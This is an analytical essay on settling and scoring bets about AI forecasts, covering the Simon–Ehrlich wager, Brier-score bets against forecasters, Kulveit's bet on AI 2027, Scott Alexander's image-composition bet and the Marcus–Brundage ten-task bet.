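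The choice of materials mattered too. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won the original bet on an index of 42 commodities, and that this index was still below its 1980 level in 2024, although copper and chromium prices were above theirs. Both men were arguing about the long run, but over a single decade a war or a recession can easily outweigh any effect of scarcity. Prices are roughly as high as they were in 1900, despite an enormous increase in production, which seems to me much better evidence for Simon than his winning the bet.

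AI forecasters face the same problem over shorter periods. A sceptic could win a two-year count bet because of a chip shortage, or lose it because one new training method raised every score on the list. Neither result would be much evidence for or against his view of the next 20 years.

### Who gains from choosing the list

Whoever picks the items should have an advantage. Suppose a forecaster has published a long list of milestones and gives each a 30% chance. His forecasts are right on average, but half the milestones really have a 15% chance and half have a 45% chance. The table gives the chance that at most one of six milestones will happen, if they are independent.

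| Who picks the six | True expected count | Chance of at most one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A well-informed sceptic, who picks the least likely | 0.9 | 78% |
| Nobody (a random draw, three of each kind on average) | 1.8 | about 42% |
| A well-informed forecaster, who picks the most likely | 2.7 | 16% |

A sceptic who wins on six items he picked himself has shown that those six forecasts were too high, but the forecaster's list as a whole may still be sound. He has a stronger case if he wins on a random draw, on the complete list, or on items the forecaster picked. Simon's victory impressed people because Ehrlich, the forecaster, had chosen the metals and the dates and could hardly complain that either was unfair. Emmett and Grabowski find that someone in Ehrlich's position should win more often than not with a carefully chosen portfolio.

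Choosing the list only helps someone who knows the items well. Ehrlich picked his own list and lost, as did Barnett and Besiroglu, and Barnett admitted that he hadn't looked closely at several of the benchmarks. People who publish a list for anyone to bet on also take a risk, because the readers most likely to accept are those who have spotted a mistake in it. Barnett was surprised that so few did, and suggested that hardly anyone else had looked closely either.

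In 1995, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet Simon that 15 trends would get worse over ten years, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the supply of firewood per person in developing countries. This time they chose both the items and what would count as worse. Simon refused because he thought the trends were too far removed from human welfare, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026). He compared the offer to being asked to bet on the weather or the state of the track after predicting better performances at the next Olympics.

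Simon would probably have lost the bet. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that the trends they could measure favoured Ehrlich and Schneider over the first decade. But Kirchner notes that the measures of human welfare Simon preferred improved significantly. Each side would have done well on its own list, which suggests that they disagreed more about which changes mattered than about what would happen.

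The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept, and that a bet is good evidence because both sides agreed beforehand on the measure. Simon's refusal is therefore weak evidence that he doubted his own theory. Similarly, a believer in short timelines could reasonably have turned down Barnett and Besiroglu's offer.

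The fairest list for betting on a class of AI forecasts is one the forecaster published before anyone proposed a bet. The two sides can use all of it or draw items at random. If the forecaster published no probabilities, he has to state some. He has a reason to understate them if he knows the sceptic will bet on a low count. Cutting the probability of each of six forecasts from 30% to 20% lowers the price of the $100-per-milestone bet from $180 to $120. The sceptic can guard against this by choosing a side only after seeing the probabilities. A forecaster who states 20% but believes 30% then risks having to bet against his own milestones at a price he thinks is $60 too low.

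## Betting that forecasts will score badly

A count bet suits a sceptic who thinks a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Often, though, the sceptic thinks the forecaster is overconfident but doesn't know which of the confident forecasts will fail.

In the 2021 chat, Cotra asked why Yudkowsky, who doubted the trends that Christiano relied on, didn't bet that Christiano would be less accurate than Christiano himself expected. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on terms, and they never tried. The terms can be short if the forecaster has stated probabilities, because these imply how well he should expect to score.

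### Using the expected score as the price

A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p*, and says so, expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). His actual score is (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sceptic receives the actual score minus the expected one, or pays if this is negative. Because *x*² equals *x*, the payment simplifies to

(*x* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

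If the event's true probability is *t*, the payment averages (*t* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which is zero when the forecaster's probability is correct. The sceptic profits on average when the forecaster is overconfident, meaning that the true probability is lower than a forecast above 50% or higher than a forecast below 50%.

In effect, the sceptic bets against whichever outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, at the forecaster's own odds, and bets more when the forecaster is more confident. At $100 a point, the sceptic loses $8 on a 90% forecast if the event happens and wins $72 if it doesn't.

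Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. He expected a total score of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, but his total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5. The sceptic collects the difference of 1.6 points, or $160. The table shows the other possible results and how likely each would be if the forecaster's probabilities were right and the events were independent.

| Events that happen | Total Brier score | Sceptic's profit at $100 a point | Chance |
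| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | −$80 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.9 | $0 | 39% |
| 8 | 1.7 | +$80 | 19% |
| 7 | 2.5 | +$160 | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | 3.3 or more | +$240 or more | 1% |

The forecaster should therefore have seen a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer. Such a result counts against the forecaster but doesn't prove poor calibration, since about one in 14 perfectly calibrated forecasters would do as badly by luck. If all ten events depend on the same cause, the result is even weaker evidence. In the extreme case, either all ten happen or none do, and the forecaster has a 10% chance of losing $720.

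The two sides shouldn't replace this payment with an even bet on whether the score will be worse than expected. By the forecaster's own numbers, the forecaster has a 35% chance of beating his expected score, a 26% chance of missing it and a 39% chance of matching it exactly. The sceptic would lose more often than he won, even against a slightly overconfident forecaster, and he would give up the large payments that make the original bet fair.

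The bettors can also use the logarithmic score, which suits a sceptic who objects mainly to extreme claims. His bet against a 99% forecast is then about twice as large as his bet against a 90% forecast, compared with about 1.2 times as large under the Brier score.

### Errors the bet does not catch

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it has no effect on the bet. If a forecaster gives ten events 50% each and none of them happens, his score is exactly what he expected, although he was badly wrong about how many would happen. Forecasts of 40% or 60% have very little effect, so a forecaster who stays close to 50% is almost immune to such a bet.

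The bet can also have a different winner from a count bet on the same questions. On the three OpenAI risk ratings in the 2025 survey, a sceptic who bet on a low count would have lost $145. A sceptic who bet at $100 a point that the forecasts would score badly would have won $9.50, because OpenAI raised a rating that forecasters had given only a 30% chance of being raised, and that miss slightly outweighed the two forecasts on the right side of 50%.

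Because this bet can pay whether forecasters expect too much or too little of AI, it is useful to someone who distrusts confident forecasts of every kind. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They expected too little of AI, and the same bet against them would have paid $93.

The sceptic loses money when the forecaster is underconfident. If events that the forecaster gives 90% happen every time, his probabilities are too low, but the sceptic still loses $8 on each event. Someone who thinks the probabilities are unreliable, but not that they are too extreme, has no reason to take the bet.

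A more serious problem arises if the forecaster chooses his numbers after hearing about the bet. The Brier score by itself rewards honesty, but subtracting the expected score removes that incentive, because the forecaster's stated probability now also sets the score he has to beat. If he believes *p* and states *q*, his expected profit is (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*q*), which is highest when *q* is halfway between *p* and 50%.

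So a forecaster who believes 90% does best by saying 70%. The stated target is then 0.21, but he expects to score 0.13. He therefore expects to make $8 a question, or $80 over ten questions, by understating his confidence. As with a count bet, the sceptic's best protection is to use probabilities published beforehand.

### Two published lists

Cotra has since published forecasts of her own that would suit such a bet. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year:

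- play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old
- organise a child's birthday party
- make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt
- make a passable visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how the story goes
- solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad.

She also named five harder tasks, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, and gave each about a 20% chance. Each of the ten forecasts has an expected Brier score of 0.16, for a total of 1.6. At $100 a point, the sceptic pays $12 for each forecast that turns out to be on the right side of 50% and receives $48 for each on the wrong side, so he breaks even if two of the ten are on the wrong side.

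In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed the list as of 13 August. Several AI systems had earned full marks at the Olympiad, and Anthropic's Fable model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Those two results put the sceptic $24 behind. Cotra thought AI was still far from completing the wedding task and considered most of the other tasks unsettled.

One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. Cotra thought AI had done this "in spirit", because it had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers doubted that it could explain the work well enough. The sceptic gains $48 if the task counts as done and loses $12 if it is still undone at the deadline. He would therefore profit if AI were better at mathematics than Cotra expected, even though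 he is sceptical of fast progress.

A count bet on the same list would test how many tasks AI manages, but not which ones. Cotra's probabilities imply that AI will manage five of the ten tasks. Suppose it manages three of the easier tasks and two of the harder ones. The count is as expected, so nobody pays on the count bet. But four forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so the sceptic who bet on the score collects $120.

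Cotra also gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. A sceptic who finds 10% absurdly high would be making a mistake if he bet on a bad score. He would pay $8 if the event didn't happen and receive $72 if it did, so he would win only if something he considers nearly impossible happened. He needs an ordinary bet that the event won't happen, as he does whenever he thinks a small probability of a dramatic event is too high.

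Most of the forecasts in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) are well above 50%, so the bet suits these forecasts better. For example, Ren and Khoja give 85% to AI writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases by the end of 2027, and 80% to a general language model beating a leading chess grandmaster by the end of 2028. They invite anyone who thinks they are badly wrong to publish rival predictions. A sceptic who has none could instead offer to bet that their forecasts will score badly.

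Sixteen of their forecasts come due by the end of 2028. The probabilities imply that about 11 will come true and that the total Brier score will be 2.90. At $100 a point, the sceptic can lose at most $160, which happens if every question goes the way the forecasters think more likely. One already has. The forecasters gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 50% success, and in May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. That puts the sceptic down $8. If none of the other 15 forecasts came true, he would finish $470 ahead.

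Ren and Khoja call their questions "quite correlated", which makes the sceptic's profit less predictable. By their numbers, it would typically be within about $80 of zero if the questions were independent, and within about $130 if every pair had a correlation of 0.2. They also give three of the 16 questions a probability below 50%, including whether AI will outperform most mathematicians in every area of research. A sceptic who expects slow progress would do better to leave those three out, since he makes money on them only if AI does more than Ren and Khoja expect.

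### Bets against a reference forecast

The sceptic can also bet that the forecaster will score worse than some simple or public forecast of the same events. The payment is then the difference between the two Brier scores, as it is when two people bet on their own forecasts. The sceptic only has to think that the reference forecast will score better than his opponent's, even if he doesn't believe it himself.

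This removes the reward for hedging, because the forecaster can't change the reference's score by changing his own forecast. He again does best to say what he believes. But the reference sets the score he has to meet, so changing it can change who wins. In the earlier example, where seven of the ten events he gave a 90% chance came true, the forecaster scored 2.5.

| Standard of comparison | Total Brier score | Forecaster's result |
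| --- | --- | --- |
| His own expected score | 0.9 | Worse by 1.6 |
| 70% on each event, the rate at which they happened | 2.1 | Worse by 0.4 |
| 50% on each event | 2.5 | Tie |
| 0% on each event, because nothing ever changes | 7.0 | Better by 4.5 |

A reference of 50% is easy for the forecaster to beat. His 90% forecasts beat it on average as long as more than 70% of the events happen, since 70% is midway between the two forecasts. If the events really have an 80% chance, the forecaster is overconfident. A sceptic would then gain an average of $8 a question by betting against the score the forecaster expects, but lose an average of $8 a question by betting on the 50% reference.

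A base rate, or how often similar events have happened before, is harder to beat, but the two sides have to agree on what counts as similar and set the rate in advance. The 70% in the table is unfair to the forecaster because nobody knew it until the events were over.

For quantities such as benchmark scores and revenue, a continued trend or a crowd median is a more natural reference. *AI 2027* shows how much can depend on the choice of reference. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025. The best score at the time of the forecast was 72%, and by mid-2025 it had risen only to 74.5%. The scenario was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5. Forecasters in the 2025 survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

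The scenario did much better on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. A forecast of no change would have been far too low, and the surveyed forecasters also greatly underestimated AI revenue. So a sceptic who bet that the scenario would score worse than a forecast of no change would have won on benchmarks but probably lost on revenue. He would probably also have lost a revenue bet that the scenario would score worse than the surveyed forecasters.

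A crowd may also share the beliefs that the sceptic wants to test. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so a crowd drawn mostly from the first group would be a poor reference for a bet about whether that group is too optimistic. Epoch AI adds that someone can expect human-level AI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if he thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to it. Such a sceptic might give nearly the same benchmark forecasts as a believer, and then neither would gain much from comparing scores.

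### Kulveit's bet on two scenarios

Jan Kulveit has bet the AI Futures Project that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo published the earlier scenario as a blog post in 2021, and it described AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026.

Under the terms announced by the AI Futures Project, he pays $800 if, as of April 2028, the new scenario is as accurate as the old one, and receives $100 if it isn't. The judges will be some or all of Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems of the day.

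Kulveit risks $800 to win $100, so he breaks even if the probability that *AI 2027* will be the less accurate of the two is 800/900, or about 89%. The project breaks even if *AI 2027* has about an 11% chance of being the more accurate, and Kokotajlo evidently thought its chance was better than that. The colleague who wrote the announcement disagreed, calling the odds "criminal" and saying that the project was practically giving money to Kulveit.

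The older post is hard to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy while listing some mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to defeat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades each of the post's predictions for its first three years.

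| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The errors increase in the third year, as one would expect further into a forecast. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period, but its predictions are much bolder. The older post stops at 2026, before anything like an intelligence explosion, while *AI 2027* describes one in 2027. Like most of the bets that sceptics offered the project, this one probably depends mainly on whether that explosion happens, which the judges should know by April 2028. If it does, they will probably favour *AI 2027*, and if it doesn't, the project will have trouble persuading them that the rest of the scenario makes up for it.

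Detail also makes a scenario more likely to score badly. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives readers specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is unlikely. If a scenario contains twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. Judges who require the whole story to come true will fail almost any scenario, so they need a way to give partial credit.

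### Scoring a story without probabilities

Graders usually split a story into separate statements and count how many came true. This gives a rough impression, but the count depends heavily on how the grader treats statements that are partly true or not yet decided.

In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard, sorted the scenario's predictions into 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure counts 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding those that were emerging or not yet testable raises the figure to 27 of 31 (87%). The older post was right on 54% of its graded predictions if partial successes count for nothing, and 80% if they count in full. Kulveit and the project could therefore each choose a scoring method that puts their side ahead.

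The tracker also counts an early arrival as a success. AI found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the date in the scenario. This is good evidence that the authors were right to expect the ability, but in a bet on accuracy, it is as large an error as if the ability had arrived a year late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use a different method in their February 2026 grading. They estimate how fast each quantity in the scenario has moved compared with the scenario's own pace, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They then average the estimates within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and average the categories. This gave a pace between 58% and 66%, which they summarise as about 65%.

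Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected both figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about AI timelines than measures of what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of method would have decided a bet on whether progress would reach 70% of the predicted pace.

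A forecast's score also depends on its starting value. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the scenario only 17% for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, so the overall score of 65% was too high. Kokotajlo answered that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, and that the uplift score was low because he and his colleagues had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began.

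As an example with invented numbers, suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and the authors later conclude that it rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Measured from the original starting value, progress is 0.05 out of an expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected value, it is 0.25 out of 0.30, or 83%. The second figure is better for judging the rate of progress, but the first is fairer for judging the forecast, because the authors also got the starting level wrong.

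They faced a similar choice over coding time horizons, the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their forecasting model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. A sceptic who had bet against the published curve could fairly insist on using the 0.66 figure.

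In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague revised the overall pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and used 75% for their own forecasts. But they had also changed the set of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions, and they split uplift into public and internal estimates. So the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that progress had moved closer to the story's pace. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a bettor can't drop a prediction they have already lost on.

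A pace is also a poor measure of accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If revenue grows at 150% of the predicted pace and uplift at 50%, the average is 100%, although both predictions were wrong. This matters less for Kokotajlo's main use of the pace, which is to adjust his dates. At a pace of 75%, he expects AI to take over coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The scenario's boldest claims have barely been graded so far. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things continue fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. A good grade for the first is only weak evidence for the second. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The April 2028 date in Kulveit's bet is therefore much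 better than an earlier one would have been.

### Authors as their own graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo have been open about their mistakes. In the August update, they list public concern about AI as their biggest error. They also admit that the Chinese government doesn't seem to have consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario said would happen by mid-2026. But authors choose which predictions to grade as well as how to grade them. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that companies were releasing their best models much sooner after building them than the scenario had implied. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

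They also included passages that were easy to get right. When they graded the scenario's account of how companies train models to follow written rules, they noted that it was already true when they published it. Other passages may be impossible to grade. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that nobody can confirm that a model is "aligned" (that it reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

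The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record shows how far an author's grades can differ from other people's. He credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares these figures with several outside assessments and concludes that he can't claim more than 50%. For the volunteer assessment, the organiser split a 1999 book by Kurzweil into 172 statements. Each of nine volunteers worked through them in a different random order, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, so a volunteer who stopped early had still judged a fair sample of the book. The outside assessors found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide.

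Forecasters who grade themselves have the most leeway when they can award partial credit. In the annual State of AI Report (2026), the team counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025, and told readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. Its success rate could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted.

Some outside graders have limited their own discretion. Open Philanthropy describes a study in which eight experts independently rated 100 technology forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or better. In a scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the approach of human-level AI, the grader listed in advance what would change each verdict.

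Kulveit's judges could borrow from both, but they would still need to stop easy statements from counting as much as bold ones. They could treat every statement in both scenarios as an 80% forecast and compare its Brier score with that of an informed outsider at the time of publication. If the outsider would have given a statement 95% and it comes true, the scenario scores 0.04 points worse than the outsider, who was more confident. If the outsider would have given it 5%, the scenario scores 0.86 points better if it comes true and 0.64 worse if it doesn't. The judges would have to estimate the outsider's probabilities years later without being influenced by the outcome, so it would be better to collect those estimates for *AI 2027* now.

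## Writing resolution criteria and choosing a judge

Bets and forecasts can't be settled or scored until someone can say whether the event happened, and with AI that is often the hardest part. Precise criteria are easy to apply but may miss what the two sides disagree about. For example, two people who disagree about whether AI "understands" pictures could bet on whether a program will draw five particular scenes, but the result may have little to do with understanding. They could instead ask a judge to decide whether the program understands, which captures the dispute but makes the bet partly about the judge's opinion.

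Scott Alexander's bet on AI pictures used exact prompts but required someone to judge what counted as a correct picture. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage left nearly everything to a panel. In August 2026, five people bet on a single government statistic.

### Five pictures for $100

In June 2022, the newly released image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts the way a description specifies. When someone requested an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander wrote on his blog that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A reader called Vitor replied with an offer to bet. He said that the program had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed to him as hard as building general AI.

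As Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms, on 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model of the day, which he would choose. The prompts asked for these scenes:

- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
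- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox, with lipstick on the fox
- as pixel art, a cathedral with a farmer inside who holds a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed.

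Allowing ten images per prompt makes this test much easier. Suppose each image has an independent 10% chance of being correct. The model then has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image for a given prompt, and about a 77% chance of passing three or more prompts. With only one image per prompt, its chance of passing the test would be below 1%.

Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Parti, another Google model, got two prompts right and a third only in its eleventh image, which he didn't count. He was less strict with Imagen. Google didn't let it draw people, so he replaced all the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat.

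Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the object on its rump was a globe, or couldn't tell whether it was attached. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Only one of the five prompts clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

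Chen's company had also shown people the pictures alone and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This is a useful check because someone who already knows the prompt tends to see what it describes. But people also leave out details that are clearly visible, so a neutral question such as "What is on the llama's tail?" would work better than asking for an open description.

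In January 2024, Surge AI tried again with newer models, ten images per prompt and five raters. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its images. DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of its ten images and the farmer prompt in two, but it never got the llama or raven prompts right. It came close on the fox prompt. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who hadn't seen the prompt described a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been. The bet required "every particular" to be right in the same image, so Alexander had two of the five prompts and needed three.

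Forecasters had expected Alexander to win by then. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and the crowd's last forecast was 90%. Alexander reports that the probability on prediction markets was 62%. The forecasters may have judged the pictures well and still underestimated how strictly Chen would read the prompts. Chen called himself an AI optimist and expected future models to win the bet, which makes his two rulings against Alexander more credible.

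By late 2024 the result was probably close. One enthusiast ran the prompts through Imagen 3 and found the results fairly convincing, but worried that Chen might not think the basketball was red enough (*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*). Alexander gave another set of Imagen 3 pictures three out of five. He tried to get a ruling from Chen but couldn't reach him.

On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, and Alexander scored the pictures five out of five. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander needed only three correct pictures, so the colour of the ball no longer affected the result.

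Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to get round the models' limits, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted this and apologised in *Open Thread 390*, although his victory post had said the two of them had agreed on the robots.

### What the pictures proved

Alexander's victory post began by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won on the terms but denied that this showed mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar examples. Even without that, success on five prompts doesn't show a general ability. Marcus took less than an hour to find half a dozen scenes that 4o couldn't draw. One, which the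 model got wrong four times in a row, was a line-up of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

Alexander and Marcus had discussed some of this before. After the first victory claim, Alexander granted in *Open Thread 242* that Marcus had a point about how sure anyone can be after five examples. He maintained only that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress could solve the problem.

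In 2025, Alexander replied that 4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Tests by a reader of Astral Codex Ten partly support him. The model drew a horse riding a cowboy and a stack of coloured blocks, both slightly altered from examples Marcus had complained about in 2022, so training on the published prompts can't fully explain its success. But it made many errors with an ordinary scene of a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20.

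Alexander had already published his own example of a prompt that 4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared 4o to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind, and he expected models to succeed once they could draw one part, check the prompt and go on to the next. He argues more broadly that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns. Critics have repeatedly named things they said AI could never do without understanding, and AI has then done them by getting better at matching patterns.

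The result is strong evidence against Vitor's view that the problem needed something close to general AI. It is much weaker evidence against Marcus, who hadn't made the bet and thought it was stupid. Alexander's original forecast of "a few months" also did badly, since by Chen's standard the best models were still failing 19 months later.

Alexander and Marcus could also both be right about the same model, because Alexander's terms tested whether AI can ever succeed, while Marcus was looking for cases where it still fails. Suppose the model draws a difficult scene correctly half the time. It will almost certainly get at least one of ten images right, so it passes Alexander's kind of test. If Marcus tries a new scene every minute, he will find about 30 failures in an hour. He will still find about six if the model is right 90% of the time.

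### Ten tasks and a panel

Marcus's own bet with Brundage is much closer to the question of general intelligence, which makes it much harder to judge. They agreed on 30 December 2024 that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does, so Brundage needs a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even on average.

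| Task | What the judges have to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh and explain the plot and characters | How many films, and how many mistakes |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Which questions are fair |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Whether they match New York Times obituaries |
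| Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games "almost any" leaves out |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Who has to find them persuasive |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How to show that a program has no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Literary merit |
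| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Dramatic merit |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Scientific importance, perhaps years before anyone can be sure of it |
| Translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Which papers to test |

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. But AI has to complete at least eight tasks for Brundage to win, and only seven don't require prize-calibre work. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, it therefore has to write a book or screenplay or make a discovery of that quality.

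The most unusual clause defines "can". The judges are to decide whether a task is technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. They shouldn't mark a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it. This protects Brundage if, say, no company sees any profit in an AI that explains films. But the judges may then have to rule on something that has never happened. Demonstrating all ten tasks could cost $10 million in computing, and nobody will spend that much to settle a bet with $22,000 at stake. So on some tasks the judges may have to guess from results on similar ones.

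Cotra had the same problem when she graded her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted that AI would make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models she consulted cited games on sale whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that in most cases people had guided the AI more closely than her strict criteria allowed, but thought a good general-purpose agent set-up could probably meet those criteria. Her prediction has therefore probably come true under the Marcus–Brundage rule, but is still open under a rule that counts only what someone has done.

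The panel also decides how general the AI has to be. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, because no person writes a great screenplay without having seen one. They rule out ten completely separate systems and any system built for a single task. An AI company could easily produce something in between, such as one model with ten different sets of tools.

After the announcement, they made the mathematics task more precise. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about it, and he discussed a narrower version with Ernest Davis, who first framed the task. The AI must correctly translate the proofs in 20 papers from different areas. The proofs may rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or on results the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading extra pages, up to a limit not yet set. They meant the change to make the task easier, but a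 perfect score is a severe requirement. A system that translates 90% of such proofs correctly has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, and it would need about 97% accuracy to have an even chance.

The coding task still has a vaguer form of this problem. When readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a similar criterion in 2022, one noted that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines without bugs either. The criterion could instead mean that the program has no catastrophic bugs, but even "non-functional" is hard to define, since people regularly use software that fails in particular cases. Depending on how strictly a judge reads the criterion, they could fail every program or pass any that runs.

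On 2 September 2026, Marcus, one of the bettors, gave his opinion in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He had allowed for more progress at the start, when he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

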